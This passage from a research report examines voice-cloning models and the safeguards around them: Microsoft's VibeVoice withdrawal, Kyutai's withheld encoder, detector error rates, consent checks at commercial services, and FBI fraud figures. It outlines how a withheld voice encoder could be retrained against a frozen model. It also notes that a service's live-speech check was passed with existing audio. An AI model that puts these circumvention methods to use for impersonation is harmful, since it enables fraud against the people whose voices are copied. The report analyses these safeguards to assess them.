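where $z_k$ is the compressed sample of speaker $k$ and $T_k$ is that speaker's text. A language model processes the sequence, and for each new frame its internal state steers a small diffusion network that turns noise into the next vector. A decoder converts the vectors to sound. At this frame rate, 90 minutes of speech take $90 \times 60 \times 7.5 = 40{,}500$ frames, which fit in the model's context of about 65,000 positions. VALL-E's codec would have needed 3.24 million tokens.

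Microsoft published VibeVoice in two sizes, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. On eight long scripts, the larger model scored 0.692 for speaker similarity and the smaller one 0.548. Sesame's open model, CSM, scored 0.685, and a commercial model from ElevenLabs scored 0.623. The 24 listeners clearly preferred the larger VibeVoice to CSM (3.75 against 2.75), so it improved on existing open models more in how natural the conversation sounded than in how well it matched a voice.

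In the model card for *VibeVoice 1.5B*, Microsoft limited the model to research and prohibited impersonation without "explicit, recorded consent". The company also put an inaudible watermark in the audio, but the software did not check for consent.

### Withdrawal after ten days

On 4 September Microsoft deleted the 7B model from the hosting site Hugging Face and took down the code, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), the PyPI page for an outside developer's backup. The next day Microsoft reopened the repository without the code. It said in a statement that it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

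Microsoft didn't describe those uses. Its list of out-of-scope purposes includes satire, advertising and ransom, so the trigger could have been anything from a joke video to fraud.

Nobody could have met the condition in that statement, because other people already had the files. The backup on PyPI contained the code from about two days before the deletion, and its maintainer had saved the models too. The model's MIT licence allows redistribution, and several users re-uploaded the 7B model. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts it to the site's widely used Transformers library. In the notice in its *VibeVoice* repository, Microsoft now says only that it removed the text-to-speech code, and no longer mentions a condition for restoring it.

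Microsoft also left the smaller model's 1.5B weights online. They were still in its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face in 2026, with a counter showing about 35,000 downloads. Anyone can combine them with a copy of the deleted code to get a working cloning system. The smaller model is weak on long scripts, but an impersonator is more likely to need a few sentences than a 90-minute podcast. On short English sentences from SEED, a standard test set, it scored 0.689, ahead of the 0.652 scored by CosyVoice 2, a popular open cloning model.

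### A real-time version without the encoder

In December 2025 Microsoft tried a different approach with VibeVoice-Realtime, a half-billion-parameter model that starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after it receives text. According to the *VibeVoice* model card for this version, Microsoft removed the acoustic tokenizer so that users could not create voice embeddings themselves. The model still needs the tokenizer's decoder to produce sound, so the missing part is the encoder, which processes recordings.

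Microsoft supplies the voices as precomputed embeddings, and a customer who wants another voice has to contact the team. Microsoft said it chose this format to reduce the risk of deepfakes and shorten the wait for the first sound. Every generated file also carries a watermark and an audible notice that AI produced it.

Microsoft measured the cloning ability that it withheld from users of its real-time model, which scored 0.695 on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2. By this measure, Microsoft has published most of a system that copies voices better than VALL-E 2, which it still describes as purely a research project.

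Users evidently accepted the restriction. The real-time model had 649,000 recorded downloads, more than 18 times as many as the 1.5B model, although its speed and small size probably account for much of that.

The older 1.5B release may undo some of the protection. That model accepts raw recordings, so its files must include an encoder. Microsoft describes both models' tokenizers in almost the same terms but doesn't say whether they share the same weights. If they do, the older release contains the encoder missing from the newer one.

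### Kyutai's missing encoder

On 3 July 2025, Kyutai published a text-to-speech model that had begun as an internal tool for developing Moshi (Kyutai, 2025). The model takes its voice from a ten-second sample, but Kyutai withheld the cloning capability from the start "to prevent abuse".

The system has two parts. An encoder $E$ turns a recording $x$ into a voice embedding $e$, and a speech model generates audio $y$ from the text $w$ and that embedding:

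$$e = E(x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid w, e).$$

Kyutai published the speech model and ready-made embeddings for hundreds of voices, but withheld $E$, which computes a voice's embedding $e$ from a recording $x$. Users can still have text read aloud in the supplied voices, because the software only has to look up $e$. A user with a recording $x$ of a stranger can't compute the matching $e$ and has almost no chance of guessing it.

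VALL-E takes its voice sample as codec tokens, the same form as its output. Anyone can make these tokens with the public codec, so there is no separate cloning part to withhold. Kyutai's model receives the voice separately, as an embedding that it uses through cross-attention while generating each frame.

Kyutai chose this restriction over a watermark, citing two problems already known from Moshi. Users of an open model can switch a watermark off, and passing the audio through Mimi erases it.

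People can add their own voices by donating a recording. In its *Privacy Policy* for the project, Kyutai promises to delete a donated voice from its public datasets on request. However, it can't recall embeddings that people have already downloaded, which will keep working.

### Could someone rebuild it?

The published speech model contains most of what an engineer would need to train a replacement encoder. The engineer would take a public collection with several transcribed recordings per speaker, freeze Kyutai's model, and train a new encoder $E'$ to lower

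$$-\log p\big(y \mid w, E'(x)\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are different recordings of the same person and $w$ is the transcript of $y$. Whenever $E'$ produces an embedding that leads to the wrong voice, the frozen model gives the real recording a low probability, and the error shows how to adjust $E'$. This should cost far less than training the speech model itself, for which Kyutai used 32 high-end processors.

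A cruder method is to blend supplied embeddings and keep the blends that a speaker verifier scores as closest to the target. Users have already tried blending on Voxtral TTS, which the French company Mistral released in March 2026 (Slator, *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, 2026). The discussion list on the Hugging Face page *Preset dutch voices* includes a thread advertising "3.2 Billion voices" made by interpolation. In another thread, a user asks why cloning from reference audio doesn't work, which suggests that Mistral may also have held back an encoder. Blending produces new voices, but matching a particular person's voice would take a long search.

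Kyutai reports no successful attack, and its *Text-to-speech* page still offers the 2025 model only with supplied or donated voices. Officially, the restriction seems to have held. But people had little reason to attack it, because they could download another model to clone a voice. In Kyutai's comparison on English news articles, its model scored 77.1% for speaker similarity, while CSM, which anyone could download, scored 82.5%.

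Kyutai used the same comparison to justify releasing a smaller model with cloning intact. That model scored 74.9% on the test where the main model scored 80.9%. Kyutai wrote that this was in line with existing systems such as CSM, and that it "thus seems safe to open source it". Kyutai was judging the release only by what it would add to the tools people already have. By that standard, and on similarity alone, the main model would also have been safe to release, since it scored below CSM on the news articles. Kyutai may have considered the main model's other advantages, such as its French and its speed, which would also help an impersonator.

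### Pocket TTS

In January 2026, six months after withholding the encoder for its larger model, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a model that can clone voices. It has 100 million parameters and generates speech about six times faster than real time on two cores of a MacBook Air. It accepts any audio file as a voice sample. The documentation includes a command that converts a recording into a reusable embedding, a step that users of the larger model can't perform.

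To download the weights for Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* with voice cloning, a user must share contact details and accept conditions. The model card prohibits "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent", along with fraudulent calls and disinformation, and disclaims liability for misuse. The user doesn't have to upload a consent recording, and the software can't identify the speaker in a voice sample. Kyutai also offers a version without cloning, which requires no agreement.

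Users can get the cloning weights without identifying themselves to Kyutai, so its access gate does not record everyone who has them. Kyutai's licence permits redistribution, and OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* provides the weights specifically so that people can install the model "without the upstream access gate". OpenEnsemble does repeat the consent rule.

Outside developers have also built versions of Pocket TTS that run in a web browser, and Kyutai links to them without officially supporting them. When a model runs on the user's own device, there may be no company that can close the user's account or that has a record of what they generated. Kyutai's list of projects also includes a tool for talking to any named character in the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* "with their original voice". The entry doesn't say whether the actors gave their consent, which Kyutai's terms would require.

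Local cloning also has a benefit. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of a person with ALS who saves their voice on a laptop before it deteriorates. The recording stays in a private file, and someone whose speech is already impaired doesn't have to pass a phrase check. Pocket TTS would also accept the audio from the school video of the young patient who used OpenAI's Voice Engine. The article is wrong that cloning had always meant sending audio to someone else's servers, because open models could already clone voices locally.

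### Models published with cloning intact

Jin and colleagues included VibeVoice among the 18 open cloning models they compared, so researchers could still obtain it after its withdrawal. The newest of the 18, Qwen3-TTS from the Chinese company Alibaba, was released in January 2026. It clones a voice from three seconds of audio, covers ten languages and has a permissive licence, as Willison noted.

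Jin and colleagues also tested whether software could distinguish the clones from real speech. They ran nine detectors on 300 real recordings and 300 clones per model, and calculated each detector's equal error rate. The table shows the median of the nine rates for some of the models.

| Model | Median equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 41.3% |
| Spark-TTS | 36.3% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 34.0% |
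| VibeVoice | 22.7% |
| F5-TTS | 12.3% |
| XTTS-v2 | 5.0% |
| OpenVoice | 3.3% |

For half of the 18 models, the median error rate was 22% or higher, which makes the detectors too inaccurate for a bank or a phone company to rely on. A low error rate doesn't mean that the voice is a poor match, since detectors look for traces of the generator that a person may not hear.

The models made somewhat more word errors on scripts from real scam calls than on ordinary sentences, and an AI judge found that their tone fitted the emotion of the scam scripts less well. Cloning also got worse when someone had first treated the voice sample with a tool such as SafeSpeech, which adds slight noise chosen to disrupt cloning models. Removing the noise with standard software only partly restored the quality of the cloning. This protection doesn't depend on developers restricting their models, but it can't help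 people whose untreated recordings are already online.

Developers also build new cloning models with parts from published ones. *MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that re-speaks one person's sentence in another person's voice and speaking style. Its encoder and decoder come from CosyVoice 2. CosyVoice 2 also produced 8.5 million English training examples by repeating real sentences in other people's voices, and the new system learned to turn these copies back into the original recordings. Withdrawing CosyVoice 2 would not affect systems that already contain its parts.

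### How long did withholding delay open cloning?

Estimating the delay requires the date of the first open model that copied voices as well as the withheld ones. Microsoft's figures for VibeVoice-Realtime allow an indirect comparison. On LibriSpeech, it beat VALL-E 2 and Voicebox, which Microsoft lists at 0.643 and 0.662. On SEED, the set of short sentences, it scored 0.633, below two older open models, MaskGCT (0.714) and CosyVoice 2 (0.652). If the models rank similarly on both sets, those two had also matched the withheld ones. The MaskGCT paper dates from September 2024 and the CosyVoice 2 paper from December 2024.

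F5-TTS, which its developers described in October 2024, allows a more direct comparison. It scored 0.668 on audiobook readers' voices in the tests by Lee, Shin and Lee, though their set-up differed from Microsoft's. October 2024 is therefore a reasonable estimate of when an open model first matched Microsoft's.

| Withheld model | Announced | Months until October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 21 |
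| Voicebox | June 2023 | 16 |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | about 6 |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 4 |

The figure for VALL-E is probably too high, because VALL-E scored only 0.580 and an open model may have reached that level earlier. The figure for Voice Engine assumes that it was about as good as the others, because OpenAI published no similarity score. Counting from late 2022, when OpenAI developed Voice Engine, would give nearly two years. The smaller numbers lower in the table don't mean that open developers were speeding up, since the same few models caught up with all four systems at about the same time.

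On a favourable reading, Microsoft and Meta gave everyone else more than a year to prepare for cloning that anyone could run at home. People made limited use of that time. The FCC, for example, confirmed that its rules on phone calls covered AI voices, and OpenAI gave advice to banks. But by Sam Altman's account some institutions still accepted voiceprints in July 2025, and the detectors in the 2026 benchmark did badly on many open models.

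On a less favourable reading, withholding the models changed only who supplied the tool. Commercial services sold cloning throughout this period. The fake Biden call was made with ElevenLabs' software about nine months before an openly released model first matched a withheld one. Microsoft itself published a cloning model 14 months after announcing VALL-E 2.

The second reading fits the evidence better for cloning in general, since a determined impersonator never had to wait. But a company that runs a cloning service can keep records, close an account and help investigators, while the developer of a downloaded model has no such record of its use. Microsoft and Meta probably delayed only cloning that doesn't go through a service provider. The value of that delay depends on how many impersonators would have avoided the commercial services, which can't be determined from the release dates alone.

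## Cloning sold to the public with consent checks

While Microsoft and Meta kept their cloning models private, smaller companies offered voice cloning on public websites, sometimes for free. Such companies can check whether the speaker agreed, but in March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, found that most of the services it tried only asked the customer to confirm this. Some newer services make the speaker read something aloud, which is better evidence of consent but doesn't prove as much as xAI claims its version does.

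### Six services and one colleague's voice

*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a Consumer Reports assessment by the policy analyst Grace Gedye, covers six free or cheap services with different safeguards. On each one, the researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio, much as a scammer might use a stranger's videos. They easily succeeded on four, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The prices in the table come from NBC Miami.

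| Service | Step before cloning | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box or similar | Cloned | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick a box or similar | Cloned | Free |
| PlayHT (PlayAI) | Tick a box or similar | Cloned | Free |
| Lovo | Tick a box or similar | Cloned | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record speech on the spot | Researchers got past the check | $1 |
| Descript | Record a consent statement | Harder to get past | Free |

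The customer ticked the box to declare a legal right to clone the voice. This doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but it gives the company a record of the false declaration, which may help in a later dispute.

Resemble AI required customers to record speech live rather than upload a file, but NBC Miami reported that the researchers easily passed this check with existing audio. Requiring live speech has little effect if the software can't tell a person from a recording. Descript's required statement was a better obstacle because a speaker's public recordings are unlikely to contain it. NBC called this safeguard "somewhat effective", while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Consumer Reports thought it easy to bypass. Consumer Reports counted four services that failed to take basic steps, and NBC counted five with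 weak safeguards because it also included Resemble AI.

Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name, an email address or both. Descript had the strongest consent check of the six companies, but little information for tracing a customer who got around it. ElevenLabs had no technical consent check but charged for cloning, and a payment can help investigators find a customer afterwards. Consumer Reports recommended that companies give each speaker a unique script to read and require a credit card from every customer. It also wanted them to watermark their audio, block the voices of influential people and refuse to generate phrases common in scams.

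Consumer Reports chose the six companies to cover a range of practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market. The researchers also used only one employee's voice, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that some companies didn't answer the researchers' questions. But these limits hardly affect the main finding, because one clone made without consent is enough to show that a service doesn't reliably prevent such cloning.

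### The companies' replies and later tests

Claburn reported in The Register that several of the companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports questioned them in November 2024. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards". Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* describes existing safeguards, evidently those of ElevenLabs, which include customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA (a spoken challenge) and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. None of these stopped the researchers from cloning the voice of their colleague, who was not a public figure.

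Gedye also found that PlayHT and Speechify had suggested prank calls as a use for their tools. A prank in a friend's voice works best if the friend doesn't know about it, so this advertising was hard to reconcile with a checkbox where customers claim the right to use the voice.

In April 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published letters from Senator Maggie Hassan to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. She asked ElevenLabs how many users had tried to clone voices without consent, and how many of them it had caught before they made a clone. She also asked for the success rate of its block on public figures' voices. In the reply quoted in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs mentioned the block and a mix of automated and human review, but gave no rates. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios.

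Speechify appears to have added a second step after the 2025 study. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, the service now shows a script for the speaker to read before the customer ticks the box. The testers found that Speechify didn't compare the recording with the script and that customers could skip the step. The script is therefore no better evidence of consent than the box, though a customer may reasonably assume that it protects people.

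The testers cloned a private person and Joe Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify's voices also read scripts from known scams, including a false tax demand and a grandchild's plea for bail money. An advocacy group wrote the complaint to argue for enforcement, and its description of the method doesn't include the number of attempts. Still, Speechify or a regulator could easily confirm or refute the specific claim that the comparison is missing.

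### xAI's two-step check

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, launched Custom Voices in spring 2026. The customer records about a minute of speech in xAI's web console and receives a clone in under two minutes. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes two checks that come first:

1. The speaker reads a verification phrase aloud. A speech recogniser transcribes it in real time and compares the transcript with the expected words.
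2. The software computes one speaker embedding from the phrase and another from the full recording, then compares them to see whether the same person is speaking.

Call the spoken phrase $p$, the full recording $r$ and the required words $w$. If $T$ is the speech recogniser, $E$ the embedding network and $\theta$ the threshold for a match, a check of this kind accepts the voice when

$$T(p) = w \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(E(p), E(r)\big) \ge \theta.$$

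The first condition concerns only the words. Meeting it is evidence that someone spoke the phrase for the check and, if the phrase is new and unpredictable, that the recording is recent. xAI's page gives "My voice is my key" as an example but doesn't specify whether each customer gets a different phrase. A transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so with this step alone, a customer could read the phrase and then submit a recording of somebody else.

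The second condition closes that gap by requiring the same voice in both clips. It doesn't establish whose voice it is, because the comparison involves no name or identity document. Together, the two steps are good evidence that the person in the recording took part in the check, provided a live speaker actually spoke the phrase.

xAI says the phrase confirms "intent and presence", but the example phrase, unlike OpenAI's consent phrase, doesn't mention a synthetic copy of the voice. Saying it shows that the speaker took part, which is not quite the same as consenting to a copy.

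xAI goes further and tells customers that they can't use an existing recording and "can't clone someone else's voice". The check does make both harder than a tick box would. But a comparison of embeddings always has some error rate, and xAI publishes neither that rate nor its threshold. It also doesn't describe any test for synthetic speech. "Can't" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports.

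The first half of the claim also conflicts with xAI's developer guide, which has the same title, *Custom Voices*. Companies with an enterprise contract can create a voice by sending xAI an audio file of up to two minutes. Only the file is required, and the guide mentions no phrase or speaker comparison for this route. xAI may vet these customers or run a check it doesn't document. But according to the guide, enterprise customers supply a recording made beforehand, so the claim can apply at most to voices made in the console.

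The live phrase also limits a benefit xAI advertises, restoring the voices of people who can no longer speak. Someone expecting to lose their speech could record their voice in time, but someone who had already lost it couldn't read the phrase.

### Why Illinois is excluded

xAI's developer guide, last updated on 15 October 2026, limits Custom Voices to the United States and excludes Illinois. It gives no reason. The website Enterprise DNA attributes the exclusion to the state's biometric privacy rules, but doesn't cite a statement from xAI.

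The explanation is plausible. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints, requires a company to get a written release before collecting one, and lets individuals sue for violations. A speaker embedding computed to recognise a person is arguably a voiceprint. If so, the voice check that protects speakers from unauthorised cloning also exposes xAI to lawsuits, and a service that only asks users to tick a box to confirm consent might collect less biometric data.

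Biometric privacy law is the likely reason xAI excludes Illinois, but xAI hasn't confirmed it. Meta's exclusion of Illinois and Texas from its Audiobox demonstration, which VentureBeat also attributed to state law, offers some support for this explanation. Texas regulates voiceprints too, but only its attorney general can enforce the law, so xAI's decision to serve Texas and not Illinois would make sense if private lawsuits were its main concern.

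### Alania-2 and its published error rates

xAI's claim would be easier to judge if the company reported its errors, as a much smaller developer has done. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a Turkish text-to-speech system that PatientDesk AI built for telephone assistants and narration. It offers two kinds of clone. An instant clone copies a recording of 3 to 30 seconds when the customer requests speech. For a professional clone, the company trains a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of speech. In a test with four speakers, professional clones averaged 0.77 for speaker similarity and instant clones 0.66.

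Only professional clones require a live check. The speaker's browser displays a Turkish sentence chosen at random from about three million, and the speaker must read it aloud before it expires after 15 minutes. A speech recogniser must detect the sentence in the reading, and the reading's speaker embedding must match that of the uploaded recordings. PatientDesk's service also refuses to synthesise any sentence currently in use as a challenge, so its own instant clones can't supply the reading.

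The team measured the speaker comparison on recordings of 13 people who had consented. At a threshold of 0.45, it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different people, so about one stranger in 220 would match a given speaker. The stranger would also have to read the correct sentence, but could easily do so in their own voice.

Both figures are less certain than they look. The team compared 84 pairs of recordings, each pair from the same speaker. Since 0.5% of 84 is less than one pair, the 0.5% figure can't be a simple count of rejections. It may come from a curve fitted to the scores. Even if the check had rejected none of the 84 pairs, the true rejection rate could be as high as about $3/84 \approx 3.6\%$ at 95% confidence, assuming the pairs were independent.

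The other rate comes from 2,460 comparisons between different speakers, of which about 11 must have passed. But 13 people form only

$$\frac{13 \times 12}{2} = 78$$

different pairs, so the test compared the same pairs of people many times. All 11 errors could come from two speakers who happen to sound alike. The "impostors" were also ordinary people speaking in their own voices, so the rate doesn't cover synthetic speech or a skilled mimic. A test with several hundred speakers, including relatives, would give a much better estimate.

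Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that for instant clones, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". They also say that the company doesn't yet watermark its audio and has no special policy for public figures. It labels every response as AI-generated, but only in the headers, the technical data sent with a file over the internet, so someone who hears the audio over the phone wouldn't see the label. The team plans to add watermarks and a live check for instant clones.

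The team checks only professional clones because they reproduce a voice more closely. Closeness is a sensible measure of a copy's quality, but an impersonator is more likely to have a few seconds of someone's speech than several minutes, so the weaker check applies to the product that an impersonator could use more easily. Descript and xAI require the speaker to take part even for a quick clone, so this kind of check can be included in a convenient product.

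### What official fraud figures show

The best official figures on AI fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center and, for the first time, has a separate section on AI. The centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, based on the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

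Only a small part of the $893 million is certain to involve cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the categories where cloned voices are most likely.

| Type of fraud with an AI link | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Business payment fraud, using AI-written emails or cloned voices | Over $30 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | Over $19 million |
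| Distress scams in a relative's cloned voice | Over $5 million |

Distress scams account for about 0.6% of the AI-linked losses. Even if every case in all three categories had involved a cloned voice, the total would be only about 6%. Some of the remaining losses probably involved cloned voices too, since AARP, the American organisation for older people, mentions deepfakes in investment schemes. The FBI's $893 million figure covers all AI-linked losses, so citing it as the cost of voice cloning overstates what the FBI measured.

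The FBI's figures could also be too low. They cover only complaints that refer to AI, so they miss victims who never suspected a clone and victims who didn't report the crime. SecureWorld's *FBI* argues that the real toll is probably far higher. The figures could also include some false attributions, because a frightened relative may mistake a human impostor on a bad line for a voice clone. People fell for distress scams before voice cloning existed.

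The Consumer Federation of America cites $3.5 billion in impostor scam losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, but that total includes every method of impersonation. The complaint compares this total with the price of a Speechify subscription. That comparison shows that impersonation can pay well, but not how much of the money scammers took using cloned voices, let alone voices cloned with Speechify.

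In one case from the Joint Economic Committee letters, a New York man went to prison in 2025 for his part in a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim described hearing "my son's voice full of terror". In 2024, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of calls that allegedly used AI, and at least two residents believed the caller. The letters don't name a cloning tool in either case, and their evidence that the voices were artificial is largely what the victims heard.

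Consumer Reports also collected accounts from people who had received such calls. Several said the voice was exactly right, and often something other than the sound exposed the fraud. One woman noticed that her supposed grandson didn't use his usual name for her. A parent checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. A man with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work believed a caller who sounded like his nephew and knew details about the family. A consent check at one cloning service might have made these calls harder to prepare, but it would not have helped the people who answered them recognize the fraud.

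The fake Biden call is a rare case in which investigators and the public know which tool was used. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reports that ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and changed its policy on impersonating public figures the following month. The call had gone to thousands of people, so there were recordings to analyse, and Brookman cites work by the security company Pindrop that identified the speech engine. A private call to a grandparent usually leaves no recording, so investigators can't easily tell whether the voice came from a service with a tick box, a service with a live check or an open-weight model on the caller's own computer.
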